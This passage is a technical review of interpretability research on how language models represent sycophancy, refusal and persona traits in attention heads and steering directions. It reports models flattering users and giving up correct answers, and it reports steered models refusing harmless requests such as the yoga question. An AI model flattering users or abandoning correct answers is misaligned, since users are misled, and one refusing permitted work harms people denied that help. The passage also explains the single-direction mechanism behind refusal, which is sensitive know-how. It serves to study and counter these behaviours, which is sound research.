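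Scoring the opening of the reply has the opposite problem. Chen, Huang and colleagues ranked heads by the first word of the reply to a challenge, comparing "Apologies" with "Yes". Suppressing the top heads in Llama-2-13B cut the share of replies that apologised from 100 to 18 per cent, but accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30 per cent to either 40 or 44 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

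The reverse also happens. In an example from Genadi and colleagues, the steered Gemma still apologised and told the user they were right to question it, then correctly repeated that *T. rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*. This reply would count as sycophantic if scored by its first word, but not if scored by its answer.

Generative causal mediation would capture both the apology and the answer, because it scores every token of the response. But it would add their scores together, so a head that only affects politeness could rank alongside one that changes the factual claim. Scoring the opening and the factual claim separately would help distinguish these heads.

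A control like the label-swapped run could also help with the haiku prompts. It could use a pair of prompts that state no opinion, such as one asking for the poem's strengths and one asking for its weaknesses. Heads that matter for both this pair and the "love" and "hate" pair would be involved in writing praise or criticism generally, while heads that matter only for "love" and "hate" would be better candidates for carrying the user's opinion.

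## Whether different kinds of sycophancy share heads and directions

Praising a weak poem, giving up a correct answer and agreeing with someone to avoid an argument all count as sycophancy. If one mechanism produces all of them, a single intervention could reduce them together. Two studies looked for such a mechanism and seem to disagree. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) found a separate direction in the residual stream for each behaviour it studied. *Gotta Catch them all* reports that three kinds of sycophancy rely mostly on the same attention heads.

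### Agreement and praise

The first study's behaviours can be illustrated with a simple problem such as 18 − 12. Agreement is sycophantic if the user believes the answer is 5 and the model says 5, and genuine if the user believes it is 6 and the model says 6. Sycophantic praise is flattery of the user, whatever the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues had users introduce themselves as mathematics professors so that any praise for solving such easy problems would be excessive.

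A model that repeats a wrong answer may not know the right one. The study therefore used only questions that the model answered reliably when nobody had offered an opinion. The right answer had to be about 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable answer and appear in at least 80 per cent of 50 sampled replies.

The direction for each behaviour at a given layer is the difference between the mean residual-stream activations of replies with and without that behaviour, taken at the token that marks the end of the reply. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen3-30B, the similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in the middle layers. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

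The model seems to represent agreement first and only later whether the agreement is warranted. Since it can give the right answers, the later distinction may largely reflect whether the claim in the reply is true.

### The selectivity ratio

Perpendicular directions could still affect the same behaviour, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered with each one. Their selectivity ratio at layer $\ell$ divides the change in the target behaviour by the largest change in either of the others:

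$$s_\ell = \frac{|\Delta \text{target}_\ell|}{\max(\epsilon,\ |\Delta \text{other}_\ell|)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$, such as 0.01, prevents division by zero. If steering raises sycophantic agreement by 20 percentage points and changes praise by 2 and genuine agreement by 1, the ratio is 10. They averaged the ratio over layers:

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
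|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

The averages can be misleading, because a layer where the other behaviours barely move can have a very large ratio and dominate the mean. If one layer has a ratio of 10 and another has a ratio of 1,000, the mean is 505.

A bigger problem is that the high ratios for genuine and sycophantic agreement could come from a single "agree" direction. Half of the users' claims were true, and the unsteered model agreed with nearly all of these and almost none of the false ones, so genuine agreement had almost no room to rise and sycophantic agreement almost none to fall. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered genuine agreement down and sycophantic agreement up. But a vector that made the model agree with everything would also raise sycophantic agreement and barely change genuine agreement,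 and the reverse vector would lower genuine agreement and barely change sycophantic agreement. This problem doesn't affect the separation between praise and sycophantic agreement, since steering towards praise could have raised sycophantic agreement and did not.

They also tested Qwen3-30B on 2,451 TruthfulQA prompts, where the unsteered model agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8 per cent of the time. Steering lowered this rate by 4.5 points in one direction and raised it by 2.9 in the other, while genuine agreement changed by only −0.2 and +0.1 points. The selectivity ratio was 25.7, even though the model still agreed with misinformation more than 45 per cent of the time. The ratio is also imprecise, because its denominator is the small change in genuine agreement, where 0.1 points is two or three prompts. Still, sycophantic agreement could move either way here, and genuine agreement,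 at about 6 per cent, had some room to fall, so this is better evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable.

As a further check, they removed each behaviour's directions from the residual stream and tried to detect all three behaviours in what remained. Removing the directions for sycophantic agreement reduced the accuracy of detecting it to chance, while removing those for praise did not affect that accuracy. Removing the directions for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, but mainly in early layers, where the directions for the two kinds of agreement are nearly parallel.

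None of these experiments could show which heads were responsible, since a direction in the residual stream could come from one head or from hundreds.

### Three modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B

*Gotta Catch them all* did test heads, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. It divides sycophancy by motive into three modes:

- **Passive affiliative:** agreeing to keep a relationship warm and harmonious.
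- **Strategic ingratiation:** agreeing, often with flattery, to win approval or some advantage.
- **Defensive conflict-avoidant:** agreeing because disagreement feels risky.

The researchers produced each mode with a system prompt telling the model to play a person of that kind. A fourth prompt described an honest, balanced person as the baseline. All four characters faced the same 948 situations, such as one in which a doctor has just praised a patient who has doubts about her treatment. The model was therefore acting out sycophancy towards characters in a story, which may not use the same mechanisms as deferring to its own user.

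Activations from the three modes formed perfectly separate clusters at layer 18, but each mode had its own system prompt, so the clusters could reflect the prompts' wording. The researchers therefore wrote 80 scenarios without personas, in which the situation itself invited one of the modes or honesty. A new probe told the three modes apart 96.7 per cent of the time, but this could reflect the situations, since each mode had its own kind, such as a hostile colleague for conflict avoidance. As a more demanding test, the researchers applied a probe trained on the persona prompts to these scenarios. After they adjusted for the overall shift that persona prompts cause, the probe was right 58 per cent of the time at layer 18 and 82 per cent at layer 22, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

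#### Removing heads one at a time

The researchers knocked out each of the 96 heads in six of the model's 42 layers and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They counted a head as selective for a mode if knocking it out had more than 1.5 times as much effect in that mode as it had on average in the other two.

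By this standard, 26 heads were selective for the passive affiliative mode and none were selective for the others. The strongest, in layer 26, had 3.7 times as much effect in that mode.

Some of this may come from the passive affiliative prompts being more sensitive to any disturbance. The paper lists the effects of six heads in layer 22, and all six affect that mode most. These include head 10, which the paper describes as serving all three modes, although its effect on the passive affiliative mode is about twice its effect on the other two (0.005 against 0.002 and 0.003, rounded). But the reported percentages imply that zeroing a full layer disrupts the passive affiliative mode only about half as much as the others, so it is not more sensitive in every respect. Comparing each head's ratio with that of a typical head would help show whether sensitivity explains the difference.

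The measure also covers only the first token of the reply. It could not detect a head that affects only later tokens, and a large effect does not show that the reply became less sycophantic.

#### The shared hub

According to *Gotta Catch them all*, all three modes rely on a small hub centred on heads 10 and 11 in layer 22. The main evidence is that zeroing these heads was roughly 7 to 12 times as disruptive as replacing their outputs with an average. A high ratio means that the average preserves most of what later layers need, so these heads may write something useful on most prompts without carrying much information about sycophancy. The paper wrongly takes a high ratio to mean that the average cannot stand in for the head.

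Head 10 also attended more to the persona description in every mode, but this is weak evidence because the head whose attention shifted most had almost no causal effect.

### Can the hub heads stand in for one another?

The paper also reports that some of these heads back each other up. The researchers tested this by removing heads in pairs, in the passive affiliative mode only, and dividing the joint effect by the sum of the two separate effects. They called three pairs synergistic, with ratios between 1.43 and 1.74. They called three others, including heads 10 and 11, redundant, with ratios between 0.16 and 0.28.

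But two heads that back each other up should have a high ratio, because most of the damage appears only when both are removed. A ratio below 0.5 means that removing both heads does less damage than removing the more important one alone. Removing heads 10 and 11 together had an effect of 0.004, compared with 0.011 for removing head 11 alone. This looks more like two heads pushing the output in opposite directions.

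The measure itself complicates matters further. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the model's logits. If two heads change the logits by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, and these changes simply add, the ratio is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert \delta_1 + \delta_2 \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta_2 \rVert^2} = 1 + \frac{2\,\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2}{\lVert \delta_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \delta_2 \rVert^2}$$

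with lengths and dot products weighted by how much each logit affects the probabilities. For changes of equal size, this is 2 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. All six reported ratios lie between 0 and 2, so heads that do not interact at all could have produced every one of them.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes real backup heads in GPT-2 small. Three heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing all three reduces the logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well has 1.9 times the effect of the separate removals added together.

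They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in any score computed one head at a time on the intact model. Finding no selective heads for strategic ingratiation and conflict avoidance is therefore weak evidence that none exist. Each mode could have its own heads with good backups, and all of them would score near zero.

Their solution is to remove a chosen set of heads, measure the effect of every other head again, and rank those heads by how much their effects grew. This ranked a backup above a non-backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. The method takes only about two runs per head on each prompt, but it needs a set of heads to start from, and two of the three modes have no obvious candidate.

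Some components that look like backups may have been active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied true-or-false judgements in four models, including Gemma-2-9B, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Most of the components they tested were counterweights, which oppose the main signal even in the intact model. When the main signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, so the model appears to repair itself. The study dealt mostly with single neurons, but opposing heads would also explain the low ratios for pairs in *Gotta Catch them all*. In that case, knocking out one head would understate its importance even though no backup had taken over.

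### One head, several directions

The hub, if it is real, would be compatible with the separate directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, because a head's output depends on the prompt. The same head can write one vector when the user makes a false claim and another when the user seems to want praise.

In this invented example, the residual stream has only two numbers. The first pushes the model towards agreement and the second towards praise.

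| Prompt | What the head writes | After zeroing the head | After subtracting (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states a wrong answer | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| User mentions being a professor | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (−3, 2) |

The two directions are perpendicular, but they come from the same head. Zeroing the head affects both behaviours, while steering with (3, 0) changes agreement and leaves praise at 2. A researcher could therefore correctly conclude from the first experiment that the behaviours share a head, and from the second that they have separate directions.

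Conversely, two heads can write along the same direction for agreement, as they would if each wrote (1.5, 0) in response to a wrong answer.

Real heads have room for many directions and seem to use several of them. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the matrices inside individual heads into perpendicular directions and found that heads known for copying names perform several overlapping functions along different directions. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent had several unrelated roles. The heads that Izawa and colleagues found for six different personas are also consistent with heads having several roles.

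Knocking out a shared head therefore affects every behaviour that uses it, while adding a vector at that head could still change only one of them. Neither sycophancy study tested this. One could build separate vectors for agreement and praise at the same few heads and check whether each changes only its own behaviour.

#### How different are the modes' directions?

The two studies also seem to disagree about the directions. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the average shifts from the baseline had cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87, so they were far from perpendicular. But every shift subtracts the same baseline, which raises their similarity. If two personas and the baseline were three unrelated vectors of equal length, the two shifts would still have a similarity of 0.5. The 0.63 between ingratiation and conflict avoidance is therefore only a little higher than one might expect by chance, while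 the 0.87 between the passive affiliative and conflict-avoidant modes suggests real overlap.

This fits the first study fairly well. All three modes involve agreement, which would give them a shared direction. Ingratiation adds the most flattery, and its direction differs most from that of conflict avoidance, which adds the least.

### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Whether two kinds of sycophancy share a direction can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in to the user on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the user made a false claim or stated a strong opinion, and the assistant corrected the claim or took a neutral position. The user then pushed back with one of ten stock phrases, and the model under study wrote the next reply.

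They built a difference-in-means vector in the residual stream for each kind. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each steered the other kind of sycophancy about as well as its own. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11 and transfer was much weaker:

| Behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B | Range with its own vector | Range with the other vector |
|---|---|---|
| Factual sycophancy | 22 points | 11 points |
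| Opinion sycophancy | 59 points | 19 points |

The ranges show how far steering could move the rate of sycophancy. Even in Llama, where the vectors were nearly perpendicular, they had some effect on each other's target behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which five steering vectors for traits such as autonomy, persistence and deference pushed the model towards the same general behaviour, although their cosine similarities were at most 0.086. Steering with one vector can therefore change the behaviour that another vector targets, even when the two vectors have low similarity.

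Baez and colleagues also found that steering Llama with both vectors, each with its own steering factor, reduced sycophancy more than steering with one vector built from both kinds of example. Among settings that kept replies acceptable, the lowest sycophancy rate fell from 11 to 9 per cent for facts and from 14 to 7 per cent for opinions. Some of this gain comes from having two factors to tune. The combined vector is roughly the average of the other two, so a thorough search over both factors should do at least as well as tuning the combined vector.

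## Refusal: which heads carry it, and how steering acts on them

In an influential early paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a single direction in the residual stream that largely governs whether the model refuses. Different kinds of sycophancy, by contrast, can have separate directions.

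"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" built difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for each combination of layer and formatting token after the user's instruction. It kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate prompts without changing much else. Adding this vector at the layer it came from, at every token position, made the models refuse harmless Alpaca instructions.

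When asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This explanation suggests that the steering direction represents more than just declining. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it may represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### How much each head contributes

The residual stream is a sum of what the components write, so one can split its projection onto the refusal direction into a part for each head. If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and head $i$ writes $o_i = z_i W_i^O$, the head's contribution is

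$$c_i = o_i \cdot \hat{r}$$

Suppose the stream has two numbers and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A head that writes $(5, 0)$ contributes 3. A head that writes $(4, -3)$ contributes $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, although its output is just as long.

Arditi and colleagues used this method on Qwen 1.8B to find the eight heads that contributed most at the last prompt token of harmful instructions. These heads attended mainly to the instruction itself.

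A head that writes the same vector on every prompt can have a large contribution without helping to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Subtracting its average contribution on harmless prompts solves this:

$$\Delta c_i = \left(\bar{o}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{o}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) \cdot \hat{r}$$

If $\hat{r}$ comes from the difference in means at some layer and position, the values of $\Delta c$ for all earlier heads and feed-forward layers at that position add up to exactly the length of the original vector. So the components' shares of the direction, unlike their indirect effects, add up to 100 per cent.

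But this share measures how much a head writes along the refusal direction, which can differ from how much it affects the model's behaviour. An early head that detects the word "bomb" and passes this on to later heads may help cause a refusal without writing anything along that direction. As with probes, a large contribution also doesn't show that later layers use what the head wrote, so patching is still necessary.

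### Patching a steered model

The heads that write the refusal direction may not be the ones that respond to it. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) looked for the components that turn a steering vector into a refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. It kept the prompt the same and compared the model with and without steering, whereas generative causal mediation compares two prompts in an unsteered model to decide where to steer. Cheng and colleagues steered the residual stream at one layer and followed the effect through the later layers, so their analysis leaves out any heads before that layer that produce the model's own refusals.

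They extended patching to whole responses as follows:

1. Let the steered model write a response.
2. At each position in the response, give the steered and unsteered models the same text so far, and find the next token each would choose. Skip positions where they agree.
3. At the remaining positions, score the model by the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered choice.
4. Estimate how much each connection between components contributes to the change in this score, then average over positions and responses.

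Generative causal mediation counts the predictable later tokens of a refusal, while a method that skips positions where the two models agree can miss them. Cheng and colleagues found that steering vectors worked much better when trained on the first 64 tokens of each response than on all 512. They think this is because refusal shows early.

Step 4 uses a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over ten points between no steering and full steering, which should reduce the error from using the gradient at a single point. It also scores connections instead of whole heads, which shows whether steering affects a head's queries, keys or values.

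#### Shared circuits

Cheng and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections as a circuit and held all others at their unsteered values. The circuit contained 8 to 11 per cent of the connections and recovered about 85 per cent of steering's effect on the score, while the connections outside it recovered almost none.

Three steering vectors were compared on Gemma and Llama: a difference in means, one trained to make the desired response more probable, and one trained to favour it over an undesired response. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent.

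The 90 per cent figure is the share of a smaller circuit's connections that also appear in a larger one. For example, 270 of the 300 connections in one circuit might appear among the 1,200 in another. That is far more than expected by chance, since even the largest circuits in this comparison contained less than 15 per cent of all connections. But it doesn't mean that two circuits of the same size are 90 per cent identical.

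A vector for another behaviour, such as writing in verse, would be a useful control. If its circuit overlapped just as much with the refusal circuits, then any steering at that layer probably has to use the shared connections. The three refusal vectors are not fully independent, because some of the training responses for the two learned vectors came from models steered with the difference in means.

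### Where heads look and what they write

For a head with query, key, value and output matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, let $x_i$ be the normalised residual stream at position $i$, written as a row. The head's attention weights and output are

$$A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\text{softmax}}\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the head's query vectors. The product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head looks. The product $W_V W_O$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes about the tokens it looks at. Steering could cause a refusal by making heads look at different words or by making them write something different about the same words.

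To test the first possibility, Cheng and colleagues froze the attention patterns. Before generating each token, they ran the model without steering on the text so far and saved every head's attention weights. They then ran it with steering, making the heads use the saved weights. To test the second possibility, they froze the value vectors in the same way. The next table shows the percentage of harmless Alpaca prompts that the steered models refused.

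| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Attention patterns frozen (QK) | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| Values frozen (OV) | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| Steering vector removed from value inputs | 65 | 11 | 81 |
| Steering vector removed from feed-forward inputs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

Freezing the attention patterns reduced steering performance by 8.83 per cent on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64 per cent, so steering works mostly by changing what heads write. Both averages also include tests of steering away from refusal.

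The last two rows show the results of removing only the vector's direct effect, while keeping the changes that pass through other components. By this measure, feed-forward layers matter about as much as heads, with average losses of 45 and 47 per cent. About half of the most important connections lead into feed-forward layers, so the heads are only part of the explanation.

#### Why attention patterns matter so little

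The small effect of freezing attention partly follows from adding the same vector $s$ at every position. Because a head's attention weights add up to 1, its output becomes

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(x_j + \alpha s)W_V W_O = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O + \alpha\, s W_V W_O$$

The last term has the same direction wherever the head attends, though layer normalisation makes its size vary with position. Steering could still change where the head attends, and therefore the first term, but the experiment suggests that this contributes little to refusal.

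Attention might matter more if the vector were added at only a few positions, since heads would have to attend to those positions to pick it up. Freezing attention also doesn't remove every influence of steering on it. Once the steered model has written "I cannot", those words are also in the unsteered run's input and may change its attention. Testing only the first token of the reply would be cleaner, because no steered text comes before it.

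Cheng and colleagues call the extra term's direction, $sW_VW_O$, the head's steering value vector. It depends on the steering vector and the head, but not on the prompt. They used the logit lens to find the words each steering value vector promotes. For one of the learned steering vectors in Gemma, most of the top 20 words for head 1 in layer 16 concern prohibition or safety, although applying the logit lens to the steering vector itself gave no meaningful words.

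The evidence from other heads is less convincing. The top 20 words for head 7 in layer 17 include "never" and "malignant", but also "ciudad" and "jButton". The paper's main figure shows only hand-picked words. Across the important heads, some words express refusal and others express harm, so these results don't show which of the two the steering vector represents.

Steering also works without most of the numbers in the vector. Cheng and colleagues set about 84 per cent of the numbers in Gemma's difference-in-means vector to zero, keeping those with the largest average gradients, and the model still refused 99.5 per cent of harmless prompts. It refused 97.5 per cent when they kept the largest numbers instead, and 12.5 per cent when they removed numbers at random.

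### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse when they can't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four similar prompts. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a fictional character, a private resident of their building, the Library of Congress or the building's management office. The model should refuse the first request because it can't know the answer, and the second for safety reasons. It should answer the other two, which are controls.

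They used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they computed a direction in the residual stream as the difference between the mean activations on the refused prompts and on their controls. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and halfway through the models' layers.

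They also report that, at the peak, each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction halfway between them. This isn't additional evidence, because the projection follows from the cosine similarity $c$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

Even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71.

The shared direction may partly reflect how Son and colleagues built the controls. Their instructions favoured public institutions and official contacts for both kinds of control, so part of the direction could separate official targets from others. But in the final layer of the tuned Llama, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses words such as "yes". Steering with the direction from either kind also generally made the tuned models refuse control prompts more often, although the effect was much weaker in Gemma than in Llama. This is some evidence of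 transfer across forms.

#### Uneven transfer between probes

Son and colleagues then trained a probe to separate one kind of refused prompt from its controls and tested it on the other kind, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Tested on | Probe trained on the same kind | Probe trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 95–96% | 80–86% |
| Safety refusals | 82–86% | 58–63% |

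Knowledge refusals are easier to detect, which could explain part of the asymmetry, but it remains after allowing for this. When tested on knowledge refusals, probes trained on safety refusals reach 66 to 80 per cent of the above-chance accuracy of probes trained on knowledge refusals. In the reverse test, the figure is only 24 to 39 per cent.

Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge probe's direction may be useful but its threshold wrong for safety prompts. Measuring how well the probe ranks those prompts, regardless of threshold, would distinguish the two explanations. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and in a second set of prompts tested on Qwen3.5-9B.

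### The top five common heads

To find heads that contribute to both kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues ranked heads by how much more they write along the common direction on refused prompts than on control prompts. Knocking out the top five reduced the projection onto that direction, and patching their outputs into control prompts increased it, in both cases more than doing the same with random heads.

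This is weak evidence that the heads cause refusals. They ranked in the top five because they write along the common direction, so removing their outputs should reduce the projection unless other components compensate. The test didn't measure whether the model refused more or less often, and Son and colleagues say it doesn't establish a complete causal circuit.

The location of these heads is also puzzling, because in the tuned Llama and Qwen they are in the last fifth of the network, well after the layers where the two refusal directions are most alike. They can't have created that similarity, though they may strengthen the signal later. In Gemma, they are spread through the early and middle layers.

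Other papers use different criteria to find refusal heads. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looked for heads that attend to an empty reasoning section before the reply, and found the most influential ones in the lower layers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used probes to find a small fraction of heads in reasoning models that work against refusal. The differences in location could therefore come from the selection methods as well as the models.

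*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that refusal may depend more on feed-forward layers than on attention heads. It copied weights from safety-trained models into their base versions. On every benchmark of harmful requests, copying only the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying only the attention weights. This shows where safety training made the most transferable changes, but not which components are active during a refusal, so heads could still carry the necessary information using weights that safety training barely changed.

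### Harmfulness or refusal?

The bomb and flower pairs used in generative causal mediation differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model refuses it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues label the mediating variable in their causal diagram as harmfulness, not refusal.

Models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed this by including harmless requests that models refused and harmful ones that they answered. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the two directions are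 separable.

Steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so comparing refusal rates doesn't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request to make a cake, the unsteered model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

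The refusal direction may push the model towards the word "No", so the unchanged "No" does not prove that the model still judges the cake harmless. For a request to make a bomb, the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that steering with it may directly produce words associated with refusal.

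#### What a head from the bomb and flower pairs may carry

A head that scores highly on these pairs may carry the judgement that a request is harmful, a signal to refuse, or the object of the request. The first two cause refusal, and steering could use either. But steering a head that carries the harmfulness judgement might make the model misjudge harmless requests, as in the yoga example, and might have little effect on refusals based on lack of knowledge.

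A control would need to change whether the model refuses while keeping harmfulness the same. For example, both prompts could ask how to plant a flower, with one telling the model to refuse and the other telling it to answer. Neither instruction could mention danger. Cheng and colleagues got models to refuse harmless questions by telling them to treat the questions as dangerous, which would bring harmfulness back into the comparison.

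A second test could build a steering vector at the head from the bomb and flower pairs, then add it while asking the model whether making a cake could cause harm. The expected results are:

| What the head carries | Patching score when told to refuse or answer | Steered answer about the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Low | "Certainly" |
| A signal to refuse | High | "No" |
| The object of the request | Low | Probably "No" |

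One head may be too weak to change the answer, so it would be better to measure how much the probabilities of "Certainly" and "No" change. Also asking about a bomb would help distinguish the last two rows, since a refusal signal should push the answer from "Certainly" towards "No". A head that carries both harmfulness and refusal could score highly in the first test and also move the cake answer towards "Certainly".

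Son and colleagues' prompts provide another check, because asking for a fictional character's phone number is harmless but the model still refuses. A head that scores highly on both these prompts and the bomb and flower pairs is more likely to carry a general refusal signal. The fictional and real names may differ in token count, so it would be simplest to patch only the final prompt position.

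## Style and persona: a few heads shared by several traits

Dividing a steering vector among the heads that write it can also show whether different behaviours use the same heads. Izawa and colleagues tried this with six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a persona that expects to fail and blames its luck. In each model, they found three heads in a single layer that could control almost all of these traits.

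System prompts, which tell a model how to behave throughout a conversation, brought out each trait. For humour, one prompt told the model to respond like a stand-up comedian, and the other told it to be a professional assistant who doesn't try to entertain. Each trait had five such pairs, and running all ten prompts on 20 questions gave 200 replies. The tests used 20 new questions but the same system prompts, so they show transfer only to new questions, not to new system prompts.

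### Finding the layer without patching

Izawa and colleagues looked for where the persona direction changes most. They computed the difference in means at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward layer, then compared the directions by cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually at first, then sharply where the heads in layer 20 of Qwen, or layer 14 of Llama, added their output. After that it stayed almost the same to the end of the network.

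Suppose the average difference between humorous and serious replies is (2, 0) before a layer, and the layer's heads add (0, 6) to it. The difference becomes (2, 6), which has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the original. A low similarity therefore means that the heads in that layer add a large component in a new direction.

To check whether the turn was a general feature of the models, the researchers also tracked average activations on replies to 1,000 ordinary questions. In Llama, these activations showed no similar turn at layer 14. In Qwen, they showed a weaker version of the same pattern, so the turn is less specific to personas in that model.

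The researchers tested this more directly by adding each layer's difference in means to that layer's own output, with a steering factor of 2.5, while the system prompt asked for the opposite behaviour. They report that only the attention layer at the turn raised the traits substantially, except that hallucination in Qwen responded best at layer 19. But in describing a later knockout experiment, they say that layers 15 and 19 of Qwen had also had significant effects, so layer 20 seems to have been the best of several places to steer.

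### The head contribution score

To find the heads within the layer, let $v_i$ be the difference in means for head $i$. Multiplying it by the head's slice of the output matrix gives what the head adds to the residual stream, and the sum over all heads is the layer's persona vector $V$. The head contribution score is the dot product of the two:

$$s_i = (v_i W_i^O) \cdot V, \qquad V = \sum_j v_j W_j^O$$

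The scores in a layer add up to $V \cdot V$, so dividing each head's score by that total gives its share. This is almost the same calculation as a head's share of the refusal direction, except that it compares each head with the output of its own layer instead of with a direction in the residual stream.

Here is an invented layer with three heads, whose outputs add up to $V = (3, 4)$:

| Head | What it adds | Score | Share |
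|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 13 | 52% |
| B | (1, 4) | 19 | 76% |
| C | (−1, −1) | −7 | −28% |

Heads A and B write along the persona vector, while head C writes against it. A head can score highly just because its output vector is long, so Izawa and colleagues also ranked heads by cosine similarity, which ignores length, and found the same heads at the top.

These were heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama, which the paper calls style modulation heads. They make up less than half a per cent of the heads in either model. (The paper's lists for Llama include both a head 0 and a head 32, which is impossible in a layer with 32 heads, so anyone reusing them should recompute the scores.)

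#### How far the traits share them

Izawa and colleagues report that these heads were top contributors for every trait, including hallucination in Qwen, even though they steered that trait through heads 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19. This is possible because the score ranks heads only against others in the same layer, and a head can contribute a large share of a layer's persona vector even if that layer is not the best place to steer. In Qwen, the researchers steered the other five traits through one set of heads, and in Llama they steered all six through one set. Which of the three heads had the strongest effect varied by trait.

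The pattern was less clear in two larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, steering worked at six attention layers between 18 and 28, and the persona vectors changed direction sharply several times. Qwen3-30B showed no clear change in direction, and its best layer depended on the trait. Some heads in both models still scored highly for all six traits, but finding them required trying many layers.

### Do the heads cause the traits?

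Izawa and colleagues steered each head separately with a factor of 7.5. Steering the high-scoring heads raised the trait scores, and heads with higher contribution scores tended to have larger effects. Part of this relationship follows from the method, however, because each head's steering vector is its own difference in means. A larger difference both raises the head's contribution score and makes the steering stronger. Steering every head by the same distance would show whether the high-scoring ones are really more effective.

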